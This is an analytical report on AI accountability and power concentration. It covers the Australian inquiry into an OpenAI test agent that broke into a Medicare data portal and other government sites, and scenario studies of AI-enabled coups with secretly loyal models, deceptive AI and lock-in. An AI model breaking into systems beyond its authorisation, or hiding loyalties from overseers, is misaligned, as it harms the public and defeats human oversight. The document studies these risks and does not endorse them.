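China relies more on checks before release than the United States does. Since 2023, companies offering the Chinese public generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Further rules for AI that imitates human companions took effect in July 2026. The regulator can suspend a service, so companies have good reason to obey.

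These rules give the Chinese state a great deal of control over developers without giving citizens much control over the state. The regulator answers to the Communist Party, and its content rules protect the party from criticism as well as users from harm. The press and the courts have little freedom to challenge the regulator. In Grant and Keohane's terms, developers answer to a supervisor, but the people affected by its decisions have hardly any way to hold it to account.

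### The Medicare portal breach

The clearest account of a public forum at work comes from Australia. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, OpenAI was testing an internal AI agent that it had asked to research medical spending. After failing to obtain private data from one government body, the agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

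*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, from ACS, a professional society for technology workers, uses almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing past test and training runs. On 10 September they emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, at its inbox for security tips from the public. The agency read the email about 36 hours later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September.

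The government therefore waited 83 days for OpenAI's email, including 29 days after OpenAI had documented the breach. It then took another nine days to tell the prime minister's office and its own AI Safety Institute. The messages also show that the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publicise the breach without mutual agreement. Australians know this because Senator Fatima Payman requested the documents and the government had to table them in parliament, which made officials as well as OpenAI answer for their conduct.

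Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) records that both houses of parliament appointed a joint committee on AI on 20 August, three weeks before OpenAI's email. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the committee in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company should have told those affected sooner, and that it had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first.

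According to ACS's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon told the committee that OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, and that the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. He agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not reported it. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the committee that his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar cases in Australia.

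OpenAI has suffered few direct consequences. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear before the committee, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. But OpenAI has changed its procedures. It now monitors models in training as they run, and it told the state of New South Wales about a later breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*.

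The larger consequence was a change in government policy. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* describes how, in December 2025, Australia abandoned its plan for mandatory rules on high-risk AI and created a safety institute with A$30 million and no statutory powers. Late in 2026 the government proposed a regulator that could penalise frontier developers. The regulator would enforce duties that include independent testing of models and rapid disclosure when they go rogue, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. ACS's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by its own agencies. One suggests a new criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their AI models. Parliament has not yet passed any of these measures, and the government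 has not published the full review.

Kwon's admission shows why a duty to report is hard to enforce. A company has a reason to hide an incident if it expects punishment and knows that nobody else will discover it. The Australian plan would give some protection to companies that report on time. That should help, but companies would also need to believe that somebody, such as an employee or an outside evaluator, might reveal an incident they didn't report.

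A country of Australia's size has little market power to back these duties. If a developer earned 2 per cent of its revenue there, a fine of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover would cost it as much as about a year and a half of exclusion from the Australian market. Australia may therefore need large fines, or allies that impose the same rules. In September it joined more than 20 other countries in supporting a call for control of frontier AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*.

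The new regulator would also need people who can assess frontier models. Prins Ralston, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, asked where they were in the government's plan. AI companies compete for the same specialists and can pay them far more than a public body can.

### The FTC and Congress

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating AI developers, and in mid-October it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The News' *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests cause harm by hacking. The investigation has not yet produced a public finding or penalty.

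On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, the same day the company was pitching its shares to investors. Curi (2026) writes in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that this appears to confirm Anthropic's warning that it would face disproportionate government scrutiny. The evidence is mixed, because the FTC had sent OpenAI a similar demand for documents, and an FTC spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had also received demands to testify, without naming them. Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems, so the FTC had a proper reason to question its executives.

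The suspicion is still understandable after the Department of War tried to exclude Anthropic. One federal judge found that attempt to be retaliation, but an appeals court did not. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that Ferguson also belongs to the White House's AI task force. Officials can use powers to inspect and punish for a political grudge as easily as for public safety, and outsiders will struggle to tell the difference until the FTC publishes its reasons. If a regulator had to apply the same written test to every developer, selective treatment would be easier to detect, and companies could then challenge it in court.

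Congress can check the executive as well as the companies. In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. He can embarrass the company with questions, but he needs a committee's subpoena power to force it to answer. Democrats will control that power in both chambers from 3 January 2027.

*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists investigations that lawmakers plan, several of which concern the government's own conduct. In November, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive after receiving what it called input from senior levels of the US government. Republicans and Democrats both asked what officials had told the board. Representative Robert Garcia objected that a president who has invested in a company should not be involved in its board's decisions. Such influence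 is harder to detect than a fine or a lawsuit because it can happen in a private conversation that leaves no formal decision to challenge.

### Lawsuits against the developers

Courts have the strongest powers of these forums, and plaintiffs have begun to ask them for drastic orders. Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to children, and in September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. In October eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

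In November a group of non-profit organisations sued five companies under California's law against unfair business practices, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. They asked a San Francisco court to stop the companies from developing more advanced models. Their evidence includes statements by the companies' leaders that AI could destroy civilisation.

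OpenAI said in reply to Florida's request that it had already paused training its most capable models, and that policies should apply to the whole industry, not a single company. The second point is reasonable, since an order against one developer would mainly benefit its competitors. The non-profits' suit avoids that problem, but a judge would have to decide whether a model is safe enough, or aligned with human values, with no agreed standard for either. Courts are better at deciding whether a company broke a specific promise or rule, which is one reason laws such as SB 53 may be more useful than one would expect from their small fines.

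### What voters want

Polls show that many people are uneasy about AI, but the results depend on what pollsters ask. In an Associated Press-NORC poll reported by CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* in October 2026, 64 per cent of US adults thought AI was developing "too fast". Eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Respondents gave up nothing by answering this way, and someone who thinks AI is moving too fast can still oppose a pause.

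Two polls from 2025 asked more directly about policy. Gallup asked more than 3,000 US adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if this slowed development, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if this meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose faster development. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 US adults and found that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable. The institute has an interest in that result, and many respondents had probably thought little about "superhuman AI" before. The Gallup figure is stronger evidence because Gallup told respondents that keeping the rules could slow development.

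Public support for regulating AI has not produced a national law in the United States. California and New York passed laws, but their size and their legislatures explain this better than any difference in public opinion, and New York's governor weakened her state's law despite public support for regulation. It seems to be easier to block an unpopular proposal than to pass a popular one. The Senate's near-unanimous vote against suspending state AI laws fits public opinion better, although senators from both parties also wanted to protect their states' powers.

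The midterm elections are a better test of whether voters can punish politicians over AI. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that, according to voter surveys, Democrats won both chambers partly because of concerns about AI and data centres. But people vote on many issues at once, and a party that wins for several reasons can choose which promises to keep. Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that the developers asked for stricter rules again on 30 November. If Congress passes no law, it will therefore not be able to say that the whole industry opposed one.

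The Australian government proposed a regulator soon after the public learned of the Medicare breach. Many Australians were already worried about AI. In August, before anyone outside OpenAI knew of the breach, a JWS Research survey found that 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity. The government proposed the regulator only after the breach became public, which suggests that the breach mattered more than public opinion. But existing concern probably made it harder for ministers to dismiss a breach that their own officials had rated as low impact.

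## Scenario studies of extreme and lasting concentration

Australia could respond to the Medicare breach because its parliament could still demand documents, question an executive and consider new laws. Several groups of researchers have tried to work out how AI might make it impossible for any such body to hold a company or a ruler accountable. They have no real case to study, so they write scenarios. They combine separate mechanisms, such as automation and a growing technical lead, into a sequence of steps and assess whether each step could plausibly follow from the one before.

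A scenario can help people find gaps in an argument and decide which step to watch, but it cannot measure how often the outcome would occur. If a path has five steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of following from the last, the chance of reaching the end is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, although every step looks likely on its own. Adding detail therefore makes a story less probable, even though it also makes it more convincing. But several paths can lead to the same outcome. If four independent paths each had a 10 per cent chance of leading there, the chance that at least one did would be about 34 per cent.

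### A definition in three steps

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), define an extreme case by three steps:

1. **Acquisition:** AI enables one actor or a small group to gain power.
2. **Disempowerment:** they use it to severely disempower a majority of people.
3. **Entrenchment:** the new order reinforces itself, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

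A company might acquire power by building a lead over years, or by gaining one suddenly when its AI starts to improve itself. A government might seize a developer's systems, or use widely available AI to greater effect because it also has a large security service. The disempowerment can be political, economic or military, or it can affect what people know and believe. These four forms closely match Mann's four sources of power.

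Power could also become entrenched in several ways. A leader might no longer need generals or directors, and ordinary people might lose the influence that comes from their work, spending and military service. A self-reinforcing lead could leave no rival able to challenge the leader. AI systems could preserve the leader's values after death, or a society could become too dependent on those systems to switch them off.

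Each step can fail separately. A company that uses a huge lead only to sell better software has not disempowered most people, and a dictator is not entrenched in this sense if his generals could still remove him. Figures on who owns AI chips are mainly evidence about acquisition.

### Coups without soldiers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how one person or a small group could take over a country, even an established democracy. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. The paper assumes AI far more capable than any that existed at publication, which would surpass top human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and could run robots that fully replace soldiers. The full path has six steps.

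1. Fewer people have access to the best AI. Rising costs, faster progress at the first developer to automate its research, or government centralisation could reduce the number of leading projects. Within each project, security rules and automation could leave only top executives or officials with full access.
2. Those leaders replace their staff with AI systems that obey them personally.
3. They use these systems to give later models secret loyalties, so that a model appears to serve its customers but actually serves one person. Each generation of models could pass the loyalty on to the next.
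4. Armed forces adopt autonomous weapons, perhaps in a hurry because a rival is doing the same, and cannot tell whom the weapons will ultimately obey.
5. The person they obey orders them to seize the government.
6. The new ruler replaces even his human allies with AI, after which strikes and mutinies can no longer threaten him.

Some versions need fewer steps. A head of state could openly insist, as commander-in-chief, that military AI follow his orders. In one of the paper's examples, the military trains robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority when they conflict. Someone with a large enough lead in hacking could instead take over the army's systems from outside. A coup would not require the whole army to be automated, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units did not intervene.

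In selectorate theory's terms, AI would shrink the winning coalition to almost nobody. Secret loyalties would be harder to resist than open ones, because generals and legislators would still believe that the forces answered to them.

The path depends most on armed forces deploying weapons whose loyalty nobody can check. If human soldiers kept enough force to stop a coup, or if outside experts could reliably detect a hidden loyalty, most versions of the path would fail. Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers could already train models to deceive users, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. They expect both concealment and detection to improve. They say their analysis makes no strong assumptions about the number of leading developers, although the danger would be greater with only one. The number probably matters a great deal for secret loyalties, because a second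 developer with equally good AI could help inspect the first one's models.

A coup could happen even if alignment failed. A plotter might use AI that only pretended to obey him, and lose power to it afterwards. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post about the paper, thinks that an attempted coup would make an AI takeover much easier, because the plotter would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily use other people to keep it under control.

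### Losing influence without a coup

Nobody needs to seize power in the path that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe.

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today. People vote, strike and choose what to buy, and all three systems also need human work and thought to function.
2. AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for people. Companies that keep humans in charge lose to those that do not. Expecting this, people and firms stop investing in human skills, which brings the replacement forward.
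3. Wages stop being most people's main source of income, so consumers have less influence over what the economy produces.
4. States that live on taxes from AI profits have less reason to represent their citizens, while AI gives them more influence over what citizens think.
5. Companies use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion in favour of further automation, so a loss of human influence in one system speeds up the loss in the others.
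6. People can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may eventually be unable to meet their basic needs.

People could get richer while this happened. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at around 70 per cent of American output. Suppose consumer spending grew by 3 per cent a year while the economy grew by 10 per cent. After 20 years people would be spending 81 per cent more, but their spending would have fallen from 70 to 19 per cent of the economy. Businesses would then have much less reason to produce what people want. In the worst case, AI systems would outcompete people for land and energy and make necessities unaffordable.

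This outcome would not meet Stead and Hobbs's definition, which requires one actor or a small group to acquire the power. Kulveit and colleagues think even close supervision might fail, because AI systems would work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee. Accountability in Bovens's sense would be of limited use, since it requires an actor whose conduct a forum can judge.

The path depends most on voters failing to protect their influence while they still have it. They could, for example, reserve some decisions for humans by law, or give everyone a share of AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues expect economic pressure to overwhelm such efforts, and they say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. The American elections of 2026 give some reason to doubt that prediction, because the AI industry's spending did not produce an obviously friendlier Congress.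 But those politicians still needed workers and taxpayers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear.

### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes a path in which powerful people stay in control but lose their reasons to care about everyone else. The process starts in large offices, where Drago and Laine imagine an AI system in 2030 that does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80 per cent less than the employee costs. A company with 1,000 junior employees who each cost $50,000 would save $40 million a year. The company first hires fewer graduates and then lays off its junior staff. As the systems improve, it replaces managers and eventually perhaps the executives, because competitors that automate would otherwise drive it out of business.

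Once AI outperforms even exceptional people, talent no longer helps anyone to rise, and wealth depends on owning capital and controlling AI. Companies and governments gain little from educating people or keeping them healthy, so they stop investing in them, and most people lose their influence gradually or suddenly. Drago's earlier essay, also titled *The Intelligence Curse*, compares artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of human work, to coal and oil. Only very rich actors will be able to produce it, and a few will control it. An early version of one chapter, *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, defines "capital" to include factories and data centres as well as money. The main concern it raises is that society will have less reason to care about people in general, rather than that some people will be richer than others.

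The path depends most on governments neglecting people whose work they no longer need. Oil income seems to have helped authoritarian governments survive since about 1980, but oil-rich Norway has stayed democratic. Drago and Laine also accept that regulation, unions, costs and sceptical managers could slow automation. They expect capable robots to arrive later than AI that does office work. This delay may offer some protection, because office workers would lose their jobs while governments still needed nurses, builders and soldiers. They could still vote and would have allies with bargaining power.

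### Force, wealth and public knowledge

*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, combines several of these mechanisms. Someone who seizes control of a government or a leading company can more easily get rich and control information. Wealth buys political influence, which helps its owner to seize control. People who cannot tell what is happening cannot organise to stop the takeover or the enrichment. The experts 80,000 Hours consulted disagreed about which mechanism matters most.

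In the profile's invented example, a company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029. The US government, afraid of China, merges American AI development under a secret council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security and advisory systems. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes to block a merger between Apex and another AI company, the council's models predict economic collapse and the proposal fails. The public's chatbots, most of them made by the same two companies, give answers defending the merger. By 2035 the executives could take over openly but have no need to, because everyone who might object relies on their systems for information.

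Wealth alone might be enough to concentrate power if one actor outgrew everyone else. A company that produced 1 per cent of the world's output and grew by 50 per cent a year, while the rest grew by 3 per cent, would produce more than the rest of the world combined after 13 years. It would probably have to keep a monopoly on the best AI for most of that time, and governments would have to let it.

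The path depends most on people failing to notice it or act together against it, since nearly everyone would lose, including many who are powerful today. In an interview with Qureshi, Hadshar accepts that this shared interest in resisting is the strongest objection to her view but argues that coordination could still fail. The profile suggests several reasons, including secrecy, progress too fast to follow, and AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that built them. The Apex example makes coordination likely to fail, because two companies provide nearly all the advice and nobody else's models can detect the bias. If five companies competed to advise the public, each would have a commercial reason to expose bias in the others' advice.

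### From ten years to permanent rule

Dictatorships have ended when rulers died, made mistakes or lost to rivals. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that AI could remove each of these causes. He describes four steps by which a government that dominated the world could fix its constitution in place.

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
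2. It gives that AGI authority over police and military AI.
3. It stores copies in several places, so that no accident can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original from time to time to check that later versions still have the same goals.

A ruler might also live indefinitely, perhaps as a digital copy, or choose the values of the AI systems and even the children that come after him.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Assadi, adds a second mechanism. Star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, so the groups that first settled space could keep what they took. MacAskill and Assadi think some lock-in of this kind is at least as likely this century as human extinction.

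A ruler could start without AGI. He might secure power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and have AGI before those 20 years were over. If each period is twice as long as the one before and he has a 90 per cent chance of keeping power through each, he has about a 35 per cent chance of keeping it for ten periods, or 10,230 years. But the last period alone is 5,120 years long, and a 90 per cent chance of keeping power for that long requires extraordinarily secure control. The path therefore depends most on AI that keeps the same goals for centuries, which nobody has come close to demonstrating.

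The forum post *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* objects that people can hardly predict how their actions will affect the world trillions of years from now. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but still settles in one slot, so past upheaval does not show that upheaval will continue. This answers the claim that nothing lasts better than it answers the claim that nobody can tell which present actions would help. The objection also matters less to anyone mainly worried about the next century, since even a fifty-year dictatorship would be bad for the people living under it.

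MacAskill and Assadi argue in their paper that people who care about the far future should not focus only on preventing existential catastrophes, which permanently destroy most of humanity's potential. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a post about the paper, replied that most bad lock-ins would destroy over nine-tenths of the future's value and so count as existential catastrophes anyway. This dispute is mostly about how to classify lock-in, and both sides could consider lock-in worth preventing.

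### How the paths fit together

The table compares the paths using Stead and Hobbs's three steps.

| Path | Who acquires power | How most people lose theirs | What makes the loss last |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled coup | An executive, official or head of state | The plotter takes over the government | AI replaces everyone who could remove him |
| Gradual disempowerment | No particular person | AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state | Each loss makes the others harder to reverse |
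| Intelligence curse | Those who own capital and control AI | Companies and states stop investing in them | Talent and work no longer bring influence |
| Force, wealth and public knowledge | A few companies or officials | They cannot see or resist what is happening | The same few control information, money and force |
| Lock-in | Whoever leads when AGI arrives | Mostly left to other studies | AI enforces fixed rules, or settlers hold their territory in space |

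Some of these paths could combine. Automation for ordinary commercial reasons could supply the obedient workforce that a plotter needs, and a successful coup could be followed by lock-in. The studies' agreement is only weak evidence that the steps they describe are plausible, because the researchers are a small group who influence each other. Hadshar, for example, co-wrote the coup paper and commented on Stead and Hobbs's draft. 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working on the problem.

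### Slow adoption and competition

Most of these paths depend on people responding too slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect people to have decades to respond. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate progress in AI methods from the slower work of building useful products and the still slower work of changing organisations to use them. Electric power had little effect on productivity figures for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, largely because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and jobs around it. Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions can adapt to AI over a similar period, and that a growing share of human work will be supervising it.

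Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse, which both require AI to replace most workers. It fits the finding that AI has raised coding activity far more than software releases. The argument is weaker against concentration inside an AI company, where adoption can be fast, as Anthropic's use of Claude in its own research suggests. They also do not consider military AI, so they do not address the step the coup path most depends on.

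They also predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI's later success against professional canvassers is some evidence against this prediction. It does not refute it, because people who give to charity may not think they are acting against their interests.

Competition could also keep power spread out, especially if open-weight models stay close behind the best closed ones. 80,000 Hours accepts that no developer may ever pull far ahead, and that fear of misaligned AI could deter plotters from using it. Davidson and colleagues reply that a lead of months would matter much more if progress accelerated. If AI research ran ten times as fast, three months would bring as much progress as two and a half years do now.

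Rapid diffusion also has dangers. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a forum post from 2026, argues that when strong hacking tools reach more people, a smaller group can disrupt a country at a critical moment. Competition among developers would do little to restrain a president who controlled the army's robots, since he would not need better AI than everyone else.

### Would fewer developers be safer?

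Concentration might reduce some other risks. In the argument 80,000 Hours describes, a sole developer would have no competitors pushing it to neglect safety, a single dominant country would have no equal to fight, and fewer people could use AI to make biological weapons.

80,000 Hours replies that regulation, international agreements and better alignment could reduce the same dangers without a monopoly. It also warns that actors who fear permanent defeat may take greater risks while a monopoly is forming. Some measures avoid the trade-off. For example, auditing a model for hidden goals helps against both a human plotter and a misaligned AI. 80,000 Hours concludes that the overall effect of concentration on other AI risks is unclear. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if many products rely on one model, a flaw in that model affects them all.

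MacAskill and Assadi illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers. In their example, a world government would remove a 1 per cent risk of extinction from biological weapons but make the whole future 5 per cent worse by reducing diversity and locking in more authoritarian control. If a future in which humanity survives without that government is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. The government is the better choice only if the risk it removes is above 5 per cent. Anyone who recommends concentrating power for the sake of safety has to make a similar comparison.

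If governments negotiated a merger of the leading developers, they might avoid the most dangerous part of the race, but they would also create a single project. Davidson and colleagues consider such a project especially vulnerable to a coup and would accept centralisation only if it were necessary to reduce other risks.

### Would rule by a few have to be bad?

80,000 Hours gives several reasons why most people might still live well under a few all-powerful rulers, although it does not find them particularly compelling. AI could create so much wealth that rulers could make everyone rich at little cost to themselves. Rulers who could never lose power would have less reason to silence or torture critics. A competent and well-meaning group might also take control reluctantly, to end a reckless race.

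All of this depends on what the rulers want. MacAskill expects people who become global dictators to be more sadistic, narcissistic and psychopathic than average. Many leaders in the Swiss experiments abandoned their good intentions, and dictators who did the same would face no consequences. A secure ruler may not need to repress anyone, but MacAskill suggests such a ruler could instead create a population designed never to want to rebel.

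Benevolent rulers could also make lasting mistakes. They would represent a narrow range of values and might never hear the arguments that would change their minds. 80,000 Hours asks what would have happened if the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. A dictator could choose to reflect on his values or give up power, as MacAskill acknowledges, but nobody else could make him do either.

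## Proposals for dividing power over AI

Nobody can make a secure dictator give up power, so most proposals aim to stop anyone from becoming that secure. They would give other people rights over AI, such as the right to know how someone uses it, to approve or stop that use, or to own part of the technology. The table shows who would gain which right, and whether each proposal mainly affects how actors acquire power, how their use of power shapes who holds it later, or what constrains them.

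| Design | Who would gain a right | The right | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent oversight branch | A body outside the executive | To inspect, restrict or shut down government AI | Constraints |
| Licensing | A public regulator | To decide who may build and release new models | Acquisition |
| Approval by several parties | Legislators, judges or other officials | To refuse consent to a deployment or an order | Constraints |
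| Law-following AI | Legislatures and courts | To have AI obey their rules over an official's orders | Constraints |
| Public compute and research commons | Outside researchers | To use large numbers of chips and advanced models | Acquisition |
| Open-weight release | Anyone with suitable computers | To run and modify a model | Later distribution |
| Citizens' panels | Members of the public | To recommend or set rules | Constraints |
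| International body | Member governments | To inspect AI projects or run one jointly | Acquisition and constraints |

### Separate powers

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) borrow from the separation of powers in the US Constitution. They divide society into four actors: people, the state, enterprises and some AI systems. An AI system counts as an actor, whether or not it is conscious, if others have to plan around it, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily override it. Each actor can hold five kinds of power. Economic and physical power resemble Mann's economic and military power. Epistemic power is control over data and information, narrative power is influence over how people interpret that information, and authoritative power is the ability to give commands that people accept as legitimate.

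The aim is to stop any actor from dominating all five. Local communities could veto an AI system after an assessment of its effects, and permission for AI to make decisions would expire unless renewed. Nationally, an independent body could subpoena and punish those who misuse AI. Organisations that deploy AI would have a legal duty to the people it affects. AI would not be allowed to decide criminal sentences or asylum claims.

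These rights are useful, but treating AI as a fourth actor is less convincing. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to grade pupils whose exams it had cancelled, and the algorithm marked down pupils at disadvantaged schools. After an outcry, the government dropped it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues use the case to argue that AI's authority is fragile, since an algorithm cannot explain itself or promise to reform. But the government had chosen the algorithm and could withdraw it, so the public could already hold the government to account. Calling the algorithm an actor could help ministers blame it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues accept that they do not settle who should be held accountable when AI causes harm.

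A national legislature could remove the local veto by overriding local law, as the AI industry wants Congress to do with state AI laws. Local politicians could also misuse the veto, for example to keep out a system that audits their spending. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues warn of "governance theater", in which committees multiply and decisions stall. A government that disliked oversight might create such committees on purpose.

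Bogiatzis-Gibbons, in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, specifies more precisely who would oversee government AI. The proposal draws on the "control" branch of government that the Chinese revolutionary Sun Yat-sen proposed and Taiwan partly adopted. That branch can audit and censure officials. A control body for AI could stop a government from using a system, limit where it uses the system, or order changes. Each use of predictive technology would need a specific law, and the government could never keep the existence of a whole system secret. The legislature would appoint the body's board, and members could lose their seats only for good cause. A president whose party controlled the legislature could still fill the board with allies. In the United States, Supreme Court decisions that limit agencies' independence from the president are a further obstacle.

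Allen, Hubbard and colleagues (2024) base *A Roadmap for Governing AI* on a theory they call power-sharing liberalism. It holds that people need protection from interference, a share in governing their society, and enough economic security to use that share. They propose that a public regulator license laboratories that expect their research to produce new AI capabilities, and set conditions for releasing the resulting models. The US Department of Energy would own computing resources that did not depend on private companies. Developers might add members of the public to their boards. They also recommend electoral reforms such as ranked-choice voting, because a regulator is accountable to the public only if the politicians who oversee it are.

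Licensing is the riskiest part of this plan. An administration that controlled the licences could withhold one from a developer that refused its terms, and the Department of War's treatment of Anthropic suggests this is a realistic danger. Large developers might also welcome licences that smaller rivals could not obtain. The plan relied on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI for some of its first steps, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A licensing law would be harder to undo, but Congress would first have to pass it.

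### Approval by several parties

American missile crews work in pairs so that no officer can launch a nuclear weapon alone. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* suggests similar rules for autonomous weapons, along with a limit on how much autonomous force one person can command. But such rules can leave out the most powerful person. The American president, for example, can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent.

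How much extra approvers help depends on how independently they decide. Suppose each of three approvers has a 30 per cent chance of accepting an illegal order and a 95 per cent chance of accepting a legal one. If they decide independently and all three must agree, only 2.7 per cent of illegal orders pass, but 14 per cent of legal ones are blocked. If two out of three are enough, 99 per cent of legal orders pass, but so do 22 per cent of illegal ones. If the president appoints all three and they always vote together, 30 per cent of illegal orders pass under either rule. An official can therefore weaken the check without abolishing any of the posts, by filling them with loyalists.

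*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes giving Congress a role in approving the government's use of AI. Congress would ban certain uses by default, such as criminal investigation and domestic intelligence, and pass a law for each exception. The government would then need Congress to act before going ahead with these uses, whereas now it can proceed if Congress does nothing. The Senate already confirms the heads of government departments, and O'Keefe argues that if a few AI systems could do nearly all of a department's work, their design would matter at least as much as the choice of its head.

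The president could veto the ban. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the AI industry, and the ban would also restrict his own administration. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, they would need up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto.

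Another objection is that Congress lacks the knowledge to judge AI systems and is too divided to decide on them promptly. O'Keefe considers these concerns reasonable and proposes an expert office for Congress, with separate staff for the majority and minority parties. Even this office might meet resistance. Lau and colleagues note reports that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

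### AI that obeys the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when users order them. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the idea extends an old principle of the law on human agents. Employees who act for a company must still obey the law, so the company cannot profit by having them break it. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) calls for governments to verify that AI agents will obey the law before giving them official power.

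AI agents that refuse illegal orders would partly replace the soldiers and clerks who now refuse them. Forethought cites South Korea, where commanders refused orders during the constitutional crisis of 2024. Legislatures would write the rules and courts would interpret them, but neither would be present when an AI agent had to decide whether an order was legal. Researchers still have to work out which laws the agent should follow and how certain it must be that an order is illegal before it refuses.

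A government could exploit that gap by supplying its own interpretation of the law. In 2002 lawyers at the US Justice Department advised the CIA that it could lawfully waterboard prisoners. An AI agent trained to treat such advice as law would have helped the CIA do it. A ruler who controlled the legislature could change the law itself, and the agents would enforce the new one.

The law also has gaps. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that an action may be harmless when a person does it but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, a police officer may watch people in a public street, but few legislators anticipated a system that watches every street and records everyone on it. O'Keefe concedes that clever AI will be good at finding loopholes and can use them while still following the law. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025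 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call law-following AI only "plausibly desirable".

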